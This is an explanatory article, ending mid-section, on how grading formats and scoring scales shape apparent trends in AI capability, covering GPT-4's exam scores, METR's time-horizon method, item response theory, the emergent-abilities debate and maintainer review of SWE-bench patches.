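# How grading format shapes apparent trends in AI capability

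## Machine-scored and rubric-graded tasks, and how trends are drawn from them

Researchers mostly measure AI progress by giving the same tasks to successive models and comparing the scores. Some tasks are machine-scored, meaning that a fixed procedure, such as an answer key or a suite of software tests, marks the result. Others are rubric-graded, meaning that a person or another language model applies written criteria and must use judgment. Scores of both kinds often appear in the same table, but they do not always rise together.

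OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) compares GPT-4's exam results with those of GPT-3.5, the previous major release in its line of language models. The exams included the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, and the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take in college-level subjects.

| Exam and scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GRE Quantitative, 130–170 | 147 (about 25th percentile) | 163 (about 80th) |
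| GRE Verbal, 130–170 | 154 (about 63rd) | 169 (about 99th) |
| GRE Writing, 0–6 | 4 (about 54th) | 4 (about 54th) |
| AP English Language, 1–5 | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) |
| AP English Literature, 1–5 | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |

For the quantitative and verbal sections, OpenAI multiplied the share of correct answers by 40 and added 130. Each section had 40 questions, so each right answer added one point. In the quantitative section, GPT-4 scored 163 by answering 33 questions correctly, while GPT-3.5 answered 17 correctly. GPT-3.5 lacked image input, and without it GPT-4 scored 157, six points lower.

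OpenAI sampled one answer to each essay question and gave it to one or two outside contractors with experience of marking that kind of essay. Because expert marking is slow, the staff did not test different prompts and settings beforehand, as they had for the multiple-choice questions. The GRE writing score rests on two essays per model. Both essay questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data, which if anything should have helped it. Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023), in *AI, write an essay for me*, objected that OpenAI gave no figure for agreement between the contractors and did not make clear how often a second one marked the same answer.

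Other results complicate the contrast in these five rows. Contractors also marked the essays in AP US History and AP US Government, where the grade rose from 4 to 5. The simulated bar exam includes essays too, and OpenAI put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile on it and GPT-3.5 near the 10th. The AP English exams also include multiple-choice questions. In literature, GPT-4 earned 73% of the multiple-choice marks and 39% of the essay marks. OpenAI published no such split for GPT-3.5, so GPT-4 may have improved somewhat even though the grade stayed at 2. Still, the unchanged grades need explaining. Either GPT-4 wrote no better than GPT-3.5, or it did and this way of grading could not show it.

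### Formats of grading

An answer key is the simplest format. ETS, which runs the GRE, counts correct answers and then converts the count to a scaled score that accounts for small differences in difficulty between editions, according to its *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*. This conversion, called equating, makes a 160 from one year comparable with a 160 from another. Software tests also score answers automatically. On HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, the model writes a Python function for each problem, a program runs the function against tests, and the score is the share of problems that pass. GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% and GPT-4 scored 67.0%.

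GRE essays get a holistic grade, a single mark for overall quality. Each level of the six-point scale has a written description. A 4, for instance, means a competent analysis that is acceptably clear, and a 5 means one that is generally thoughtful and well developed. The grader picks the description that fits best.

An analytic rubric awards points for each criterion separately. Herbold and colleagues had secondary-school teachers use one to rate short essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 topics, and GPT-4 scored significantly higher on logical structure, language complexity, vocabulary richness and the linking of the text. These separate scores are more informative than one grade, provided the graders judge each criterion by itself. If graders write 4/4/4/4 because an essay seems adequate overall, the four scores contain no more information than a holistic grade. Testing specialists call this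 a halo effect. GMAC, the council behind the GMAT business-school admission test, looked for it by having experienced readers rescore 150 holistically marked essays in four domains.

In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. OpenAI also ran a comparison of this kind, in which human labellers saw the two models' answers to 5,214 user prompts in random order, without knowing which model had produced which. They preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts. The same report therefore shows the two models level on essays but GPT-4 clearly ahead on open-ended answers generally. However, everyday requests differ from exam essays, and a win rate doesn't measure how good either answer was.

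An LLM judge is a language model that grades in place of a person, using the same criteria, so it can work in any format that calls for judgment. In *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), for example, GPT-4 gave holistic marks to essays that students had written for the GRE and for Praxis, a test for teachers. The median GPT-4 mark was a point higher than the human mark for essays that human raters had given a 1, 2 or 3, and a point lower for essays they had given a 6.

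### Drawing the trend

Analysts draw a trend by plotting each model's score against its release date and fitting a line. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example. It comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, that take a skilled person anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Then they ran each AI model about eight times per task. Automatic scorers marked every run, and the researchers converted graded results to a pass or a fail using a threshold based on human performance.

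For each model they fitted a curve for the chance of success:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a skilled person, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$, the model's time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its running figures, that the time horizon does not measure how long a model can work unattended, and that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

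Kwa and colleagues then plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date and fitted a straight line by least squares. A straight line on that chart means steady doubling, and they found one doubling every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. (Progress on checkable tasks has since sped up, according to Epoch AI, a research group, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.)

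They trusted the slope more than any single point on it. If the task set is too easy, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the line without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) measured this effect by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Errors that all models share do little harm to a trend. Human judgment leaves more room than an automatic scorer for the harmful kind, which differ from one model generation to the next.

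### What a score consists of

A simple model of a score helps to keep these errors apart:

$$\text{observed score} = f(\text{ability}) + \text{severity} + \text{random error}$$

The function $f$ is the scale: it converts ability into points. Severity is how strict the grader is on average, compared with other graders of the same work, and it counts as negative for a strict grader and positive for a lenient one. Random error covers whatever would change on a repeat, such as a lucky question, an unusually weak essay from the same model or a grader's off day. Subtracting one generation's score from the next gives

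$$\text{change in score} = \big[f(a_2) - f(a_1)\big] + (s_2 - s_1) + (e_2 - e_1)$$

where $a$, $s$ and $e$ stand for ability, severity and random error. Only the bracket has anything to do with the models' ability, and even there the change has passed through $f$.

AP grades illustrate what $f$ can do. A 2 in AP English Language covers everyone from about the 14th to the 44th percentile, so a model could overtake nearly a third of the candidates and keep the same grade. GPT-3.5 already had the top grade, a 5, in AP Art History, AP Psychology and AP Environmental Science, so GPT-4 could only match it. Time horizons also have a scale problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI. An increase in the horizon from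 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects a much smaller gain in ability than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

If the same graders mark two model generations equally strictly, their strictness cancels out of the difference in scores, but a change of grader can shift the scores by itself. In *Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (2024), GPT-4 with a basic prompt gave a set of student essays an average grade of 5.60, while human graders gave 4.95. If humans had graded one model generation and GPT-4 the next, the average would have risen by 0.65 points with no change in the writing. The instructions also matter, since GPT-4's average was 5.03 when its prompt included the grading criteria. Scoring against an answer key does not vary in strictness, though someone may still change the questions.

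Only random error shrinks with more data. The average score of 100 independent essays has a tenth of the random error of a single essay's score. If the same strict grader marks all of them, adding more essays doesn't correct for the strictness.

The sum is a simplification because a single severity figure can't describe every judge. GPT-4, for example, tends to mark weak GRE essays up and the best ones down, so it is lenient at one end of the scale and strict at the other. In the model, this changes $f$ by compressing the scale, which makes gains look smaller.

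### The two GPT-4 essays

ETS's *Reliability and Standard Error of Measurement* gives figures for human test-takers that roughly indicate how large a gain had to be for OpenAI's GRE comparison to detect it. ETS uses the typical measurement error to calculate how far apart two scores must be before the difference probably reflects more than that error, at about 95% confidence. The threshold is roughly 7 points for the quantitative section, 9 for the verbal and 1.1 for writing. GPT-4's quantitative and verbal gains of 16 and 15 points are well above it, and its gains without image input, 10 and 11 points, also exceed it. In writing, GPT-4 would have had to rise from a 4 to above a 5 to exceed the threshold.

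These thresholds fit OpenAI's test only loosely. The writing threshold is for the current GRE, which has one essay. GPT-4 wrote two, which lowers the threshold. But ETS's two ratings of an essay agree about 97% of the time, and nobody knows whether OpenAI's contractors were that consistent. If they were less consistent, the threshold would be higher.

In a later and much larger test, *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected 200 essays from each of ten models, 100 on each of two GRE questions. Professional GRE raters marked them without knowing that any came from a machine. GPT-3.5 averaged 4.42, GPT-4 averaged 4.53, and GPT-4o, a 2024 successor, averaged 4.67. Based on the published spread of marks, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 0.06. GPT-4's lead of 0.11 over GPT-3.5 therefore falls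 just short of the usual standard for significance, while GPT-4o's lead of 0.25 is about four standard errors. The uncertainty about GRE writing in general is larger, because the test used only two questions. Still, the averages rise with each successive model. The gain of 0.11 is a tenth of the difference ETS would want to see between two individual scores, so OpenAI's test, with two essays per model, had almost no chance of detecting it.

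The choice of grader mattered here as well. Zhong and colleagues also ran the essays through e-rater, an ETS program that scores writing from features such as grammar errors and word length. It scored GPT-3.5 at 5.00 and GPT-4 at 5.01, and gave a 5 to more than nine in ten essays from each. The researchers attribute this to ETS having built e-rater around human writing, whereas these essays had almost faultless language but shallow content, which the human raters noticed.

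Noise is therefore enough to explain the tie in OpenAI's table, but the writing gain is still small. ETS's figures imply that human scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points in writing, 9 in verbal and 10 in quantitative. GPT-4 gained around one and a half standard deviations on the machine-scored sections, but only a little over a tenth of one in writing in the larger study. Scoring more essays would not close the gap between those gains. Part of it may come from the scale, because the raters gave a 4 or a 5 to 93.5% of GPT-3.5's essays and 97.5% of GPT-4's. Almost all the essays therefore fell within two neighbouring grades, and the averages do not measure how much better an essay has to be to move from one to the other.

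## How the scoring scale changes the shape of a trend

A steady rise in ability can look flat, steep or sudden on a chart, depending on the scale that converts ability into points. Item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam designers use to compare questions and candidates, describes the conversion with a formula:

$$\text{chance of success} = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the ability of the person or model, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a$, the discrimination, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. METR's time-horizon curve is a version of this formula, with the logarithm of the horizon as ability and the logarithm of the task's length as difficulty.

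Suppose five model generations have abilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so that each improves on the last by the same amount. They take three tests, and within each test every question is equally hard. With $a = 1$, the formula gives these expected scores:

| Test | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ($b = -3$) | 95.3% | 98.2% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium ($b = 2$) | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% |
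| Hard ($b = 7$) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% |

An analyst who had only the easy test would conclude that progress had almost stopped. One who had only the hard test would conclude that the models could hardly do the work, and might be surprised when generations 7 and 8 scored 27% and 50%.

The slope of the curve is $a\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. It is greatest when $p$ is one half and shrinks towards zero at both ends. Random error matters more where the slope is shallow. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error of a model's estimated ability is $1/\big(a\sqrt{100\,p(1-p)}\big)$. With $a = 1$, this is 0.2 units for a model whose ability matches the test's difficulty and about 0.75 units for a model four units above or below it. Measuring the second model as precisely as the first would take about 14 times as many questions. Most real tests mix easy and hard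 questions, which widens the range they cover but leaves fewer questions informative about any one model.

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, for example, scored about one percentage point apart on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from US history to law, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version, the gap was 9 points. By early 2026 the top scores on MMLU-Pro were close together too, with the 15 leading models all between 87% and just over 91%.

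### Guessing floors and top grades

Multiple-choice tests have a floor above zero, because a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. Test designers allow for this by adding a guessing rate $c$ to the formula:

$$\text{chance of success} = c + (1 - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

With four options, $c$ is about 0.25. A model that knows 4% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 28% on average, but on a test of 100 questions, luck moves a guesser's score by about four points in either direction, so early progress is hard to distinguish from luck. The floor also shrinks gains that are large enough to detect, since learning the answers to another 20% of the questions adds only 15 points. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, which lowers the floor to 10%.

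Scales used by human graders usually have a different problem, which is that they have few possible grades. Suppose the true quality of a model's essays rises from 4.0 to 4.4 on the GRE's six-point scale, and graders round each essay to the nearest whole grade. If the essays vary in quality with a standard deviation of 0.5, many of them move from a 4 to a 5, and the average grade rises by the full 0.4. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, few essays move up and the average rises by only 0.16. Slightly inconsistent graders reduce this problem, because their errors raise some borderline essays from a 4 to a 5. Language models tend to write to a consistent standard, so rounding may have hidden part of their gain on GRE essays, where almost every essay got a 4 or a 5.

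Averaging grades can't reveal improvement beyond the highest grade. Exam boards define that grade by what very good students can do, so an essay that a professional would envy gets the same mark as one that just qualifies. A law-school exam capped at an A has the same limit. Adding levels to the rubric would help only if graders could tell them apart.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Many machine-scored tasks give credit only when everything is right. A program with nine working functions and one broken one usually fails its tests. If a task needs ten correct steps, and the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing it is the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power:

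| Per-step accuracy | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing the task | 0.1% | 3% | 35% | 60% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 3 points to the success rate, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, an improvement one quarter the size, adds 25. If per-step accuracy rose steadily from one generation to the next, the success rate would stay near zero for several generations and then rise sharply.

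A pass mark does much the same to work that has no separate steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes the pass rate as

$$A_s = \mathbb{P}\{Z_s > \tau\}$$

where $Z_s$ is the underlying quality of the answers from a model of size $s$ and $\tau$ is the pass mark. Suppose quality varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1, and the pass mark is 3. As average quality rises from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and 4, the pass rate goes from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%. Someone who asks each new model for research ideas, and remembers only whether any of them were usable, is applying a pass mark too. That person could see years of failure while the ideas were getting steadily closer to the mark.

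### The argument over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about this effect since Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, described abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They called these abilities emergent and held that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. Their charts have model size on the horizontal axis instead of the release dates on a progress chart, but the arithmetic of the scoring scale is the same.

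*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that the metric produces many of the apparent jumps in ability as models grow. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model's accuracy on each token improves smoothly with size, its chance of getting a five-token answer exactly right is roughly that accuracy to the fifth power, which stays low at first and then rises steeply. The researchers tested this by having models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The models seemed to acquire these skills suddenly when scored by exact match. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, and found that performance improved smoothly with size.

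Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the smaller models' accuracy had never been zero. A test can't measure a success rate much below one divided by the number of questions. For example, a model with a true success rate of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. When they generated more arithmetic questions, every model in the family did better than chance, even when graded by exact match.

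"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" extends its analysis to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, which give an answer either full credit or none. The paper also deliberately produces apparent emergence in small image-recognition networks, for example by giving credit only when a network classifies several images in a row correctly.

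In one of several replies, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepted that partial credit smooths some of the curves but questioned whether it measures anything that matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and being close doesn't make 37 more useful. He also pointed out that nobody had shown how to use the smooth measure to predict when the exact-match score would rise sharply, and that on some tasks the jump remained even with partial credit.

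The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes part of the BIG-Bench analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, who screened for emergence by dividing a metric's total rise by the median step between neighbouring model sizes. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% score only 8.5 (a total rise of 85 points divided by a median step of 10). This is below the threshold for emergence, even though the last step is a jump of 70 points.

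Other researchers looked for jumps that remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared them by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in its training text. On MMLU, accuracy stayed around 25%, the score expected from guessing, until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The same turning point appeared when they measured the probability the model assigned to the correct option, a continuous metric. On easier tests, scores rose from the start. So the flat stretch on MMLU was real, in the sense that the models had not yet begun to prefer the right answers.

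Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, traced some jumps to luck in training. They trained small models on addition from hundreds of random starting points and tested them on longer sums than they had seen. At many sizes, some models had learned a general method and others had not, so the results fell into two clusters. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one model per size would see a sudden jump when a model happened to learn the method. The clusters remained when the team replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error.

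They found something similar in a language model with half a billion parameters, whose final layer they reset and retrained 80 times. Some of the retrained models scored near 0% on MMLU because they never learned to reply in the multiple-choice format, while others scored 25% or more. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions scores about 25%, so a rise from 0% to 25% shows that a model has learned the answer format but reveals very little about what it knows.

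Together, these studies support a limited version of the 2023 argument. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves wrote that language models may well have emergent abilities and that their criticism applied to some of the claimed examples. The choice of metric can create a jump, and it probably did in much of the early evidence, but Du's and Zhao's results show that it isn't the only cause. *From Approximation to Emergence* sets a reasonable standard, under which a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds across different metrics, prompts and subsets of the questions, and if someone can identify a mechanism inside the model. A success rate stuck near zero is therefore weak evidence that nothing is improving, and checking requires a finer measure of the same work.

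### Twelve models and one research paper

Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study on whether human judgment has thresholds of this kind. A 2026 experiment shows how much a verdict and a finer count can differ on a research task, though it doesn't settle that question. An AI safety researcher gave 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each to reproduce an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei.

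In the original experiment, a small neural network acts as the judge and must identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two debaters take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. A search algorithm chooses their moves. A reproduction has to train the judge and build the debate game. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met.

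Under pass/fail grading, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, after which most succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 could define the image classifier but tended to train it on whole images or let the debaters play at random. GPT-4 Turbo often left the hardest parts as empty placeholders. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, built a real search tree and debate in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close, with code that looked mostly right but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns that made the two debaters cooperate.

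The power law for multi-step tasks would predict this. If each of 14 requirements has the same independent chance of being met, a model that meets 80% of them on average will produce a fully correct version about 4% of the time, and a model that meets 95% will do so about half the time.

The experiment covers a single task, with three attempts per model, and the same person wrote the checklist and did the scoring. The task was mostly programming, so it may not be typical of research that depends on judgment. The count is also imperfect because it gives the missing minus sign the same weight as any other unmet requirement, although that one mistake turns the debate into a different game and makes the results worthless. Someone who needs a working reproduction is right to care about the verdict, but the count is more informative about whether models are getting closer to one. In this case,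 it showed progress about three years before the verdict did.

### Pairwise ratings and moving opponents

Pairwise comparison avoids a fixed top grade, since there is always room for a better answer to win. The best-known example is Arena, a website where people put a request to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their ratings:

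$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The Elo formula is the item response formula with an opponent in place of a question. A model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning.

But the opponents improve too, which makes the ratings easy to misread. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another, while the top four had spanned about 97 points a year earlier. By the formula, people would prefer the first model to the fourth about 64% of the time with a gap of 97 points, and about 53% of the time with the actual 2026 gap of 22. The companies' models had become harder to tell apart, but the gap between them doesn't measure how fast they were improving.

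On Arena, progress shows up only in comparisons with older models. OpenAI led in early 2023 with a rating of 1,322, and Anthropic led in March 2026 with 1,503. Taken at face value, the difference implies that people would choose the newer model's answer about 74% of the time. This figure might understate the improvement, because both models can answer many everyday requests well, and then the vote may depend on taste. Stanford HAI notes that voters can favour an answer for its length, style or position, and that companies may tune their models to the site. A narrowing gap could therefore mean that the models have become equally good, or that voters' requests no longer reveal the differences.

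### The Y-axis objection

Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that we shouldn't read meaning into the shape of a progress curve on most benchmarks. A typical benchmark is an assortment of tasks, and a model's score is the fraction it solves. These scores can rank models, at least roughly, but they don't measure how far apart the models' capabilities are. If many of the tasks are clustered around one level of difficulty, progress will look fast as models pass through that level and slow before and after it.

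Her example is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Its original three tiers had 300 problems, so a jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved. That could reflect a real acceleration in mathematical ability, or the model could have picked up one technique that solves 60 similar problems. The score would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at which problems the model solved.

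Item response theory only partly resolves the objection. If every question has the same discrimination, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every question by the same factor, so the unit has a definite meaning. But it measures success on questions like these, and equal steps in it need not be equal steps in mathematical skill. The logistic curve is also a convention, and another S-shaped curve might fit the results about as well but space the models differently.

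Some conclusions don't depend on how the scores are spaced. If one company's model reaches a given score in January and a rival's reaches it in June, the rival is five months behind on that test, whatever the spacing. Lizka accepts these comparisons and is also more comfortable with measures that have natural units. Her examples include Elo ratings, where the unit is a chance of winning, and METR's time horizons, where the unit is working time.

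Time horizons are a good test of how far natural units help. Everyone agrees on what a minute is, but METR's method also assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in October 2026 and let METR's data determine the shape:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that AI system $j$ completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $\alpha_j$ is the system's ability, $\beta$ is a slope that all systems share, and $f$ is a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty. The curve was fitted on some families of tasks and used to predict results on others. Its predictions were better than those of a straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures, though for most individual systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

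The curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat. To find a system's horizon, one converts its ability to a difficulty, then uses the curve in reverse to convert that difficulty to minutes. Where the curve is flat, a small gain in ability produces a big jump in the horizon. In Nguyen and Fithian's estimates, a system with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar chances of success on tasks lasting from seconds to hours, but on METR's chart the second system is almost two doublings ahead. Models of the GPT-4 era passed through this range, so the apparent leaps in their horizons overstate how much they had improved.

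Nguyen and Fithian's analysis still shows the overall trend, and they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their method doesn't use release dates, so it could not have introduced the trend. When they rescaled their ability estimates $\alpha_j$ to fit METR's chart, the estimates almost coincided with METR's points, and matched them more closely than their own re-estimated horizons did. METR's logarithmic chart is therefore a good chart of ability on these tasks, but its labels in minutes are doubtful between 2 and 30 minutes.

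That agreement is with the logarithm of the horizon, and progress looks very different on a logarithmic axis than on an ordinary one. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If ability were proportional to minutes, this upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic chart it is about 1.3 doublings, which is a large step but of an ordinary kind. The same data can therefore show exponential progress in minutes and steady progress in ability.

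METR's tasks run up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the nearly straight relationship between task length and difficulty continues beyond that. With models improving at the same pace as before, horizons would rise sharply if tasks lasting several weeks were hardly any harder for AI than tasks lasting several days, and would level off if difficulty rose unusually fast over that range.

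## Code: passing automated tests and passing expert review

Researchers can grade code by running automated tests or by having an experienced programmer read it. They have applied both methods to the same code from several models, so programming is a good area for checking whether the choice of grader changes a trend.

Most of this work uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task started as an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request. A developer responded with a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code, and the maintainers merged it into the main version. The benchmark gives a model the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and the model has to write its own patch.

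*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that each task in the benchmark has two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and pass once a patch resolves the issue. Tests in the second pass both before and after the human fix, so they catch a patch that breaks something else. The model can't see the tests and gets credit only if its patch passes all of them.

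Automated tests check what the code does on the inputs the test writers thought of. They don't check whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions, duplicates an existing function or is well documented. Maintainers care about these things because they may have to work with the code for years.

### An early trial with 18 tasks

In August 2025, METR made a small comparison of the two standards to try to explain why two of its findings seemed to conflict. Its time-horizon method suggested that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete hour-long software tasks about half the time. But in METR's controlled trial earlier that year, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when they used AI tools, and many of their tasks were about an hour long.

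METR's *Research Update* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two of the projects in that trial. Human developers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. The model's code passed all of the developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR staff then read 15 of the patches and judged none fit to merge as it stood. Of the four that had passed the developers' tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and one didn't do its main job correctly.

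Finding no mergeable patches among four that passed the tests is weak evidence. If 40% of test-passing patches were mergeable, a sample of four would contain none about 13% of the time. Both projects were large and demanding, and the reviewers were METR staff rather than maintainers. Their rough estimates of repair time are more informative than their verdicts. They thought a person would need 26 minutes to finish a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original job had taken. A count of mergeable patches doesn't measure the other two thirds of the work.

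### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026 METR published a larger study, this time with real maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues. Two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

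The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally work, and either accepted each one or asked for changes. METR told them to apply their usual standards but ignore missing tests, since nobody had asked the models to write any. The maintainers did not have the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, but they knew that the patches had passed a set of tests.

METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch. This matters because some maintainers now reject code for looking machine-made. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, studied pull requests that maintainers had flagged as "AI slop", meaning low-quality generated code. Most maintainers gave no reason, and the reasons others gave ranged from build failures to "looks AI to me". METR's blinding was imperfect, since AI code has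 recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember a human patch from years before.

Maintainers reviewed patches from different models for the same issue, so they could have become stricter or more lenient with later patches. METR checked for this and found no sign of it.

For the main analysis, METR counted any patch that failed the automated tests as rejected, so maintainers needed to review only the 265 that passed. METR checked this shortcut using the study's other 31 patches, which had failed the tests. These covered 27 issues, and for only one issue was there a failed patch that a maintainer would accept.

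#### The human baseline

Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with their own past decisions, so METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The four maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

Most of the rejected human patches were close to acceptable. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they put about 85% of them at 80% or higher. METR treated the 68% as the most that a good patch could expect from these reviewers and divided every model's acceptance rate by it:

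$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{\text{share of patches accepted}}{0.68}$$

A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. The division assumes that reviewers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they sometimes accept bad ones, the adjusted score is too high.

Even after this adjustment, the automated tests gave scores 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers did, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

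METR notes that each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments and try again. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. The study therefore shows that a model scoring 60% on SWE-bench Verified can't necessarily resolve 60% of real issues unaided, but not that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

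### Is the gap getting wider?

Whether the maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the test scores matters more for the study of trends. METR fitted a straight line to each set of scores against the models' release dates. The test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5. This difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%, and METR calls it only suggestive.

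It also changes a great deal from one version of the analysis to another. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Version of the analysis | Gap in level, points | Gap in slope, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Without the baseline adjustment | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Over 80% of the way to mergeable, unadjusted | 23.8 (2.0) | 12.3 (4.0) |
| Record-setting models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
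| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap in level is large in every row. Leaving out GPT-5, the only one of the five models that did not set a record when it came out, shrinks the gap in slope from 9.6 points to 4.1, and the gap is no longer statistically significant even at the 10% level. On scikit-learn the gap in slope reverses, with the maintainers' scores rising faster than the test scores.

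The slope gaps for scikit-learn and Sphinx differ by 33.5 points a year, about 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. However, only one maintainer reviewed the Sphinx patches, so nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the project or from that person's taste.

#### Why the adjustment changes the slope

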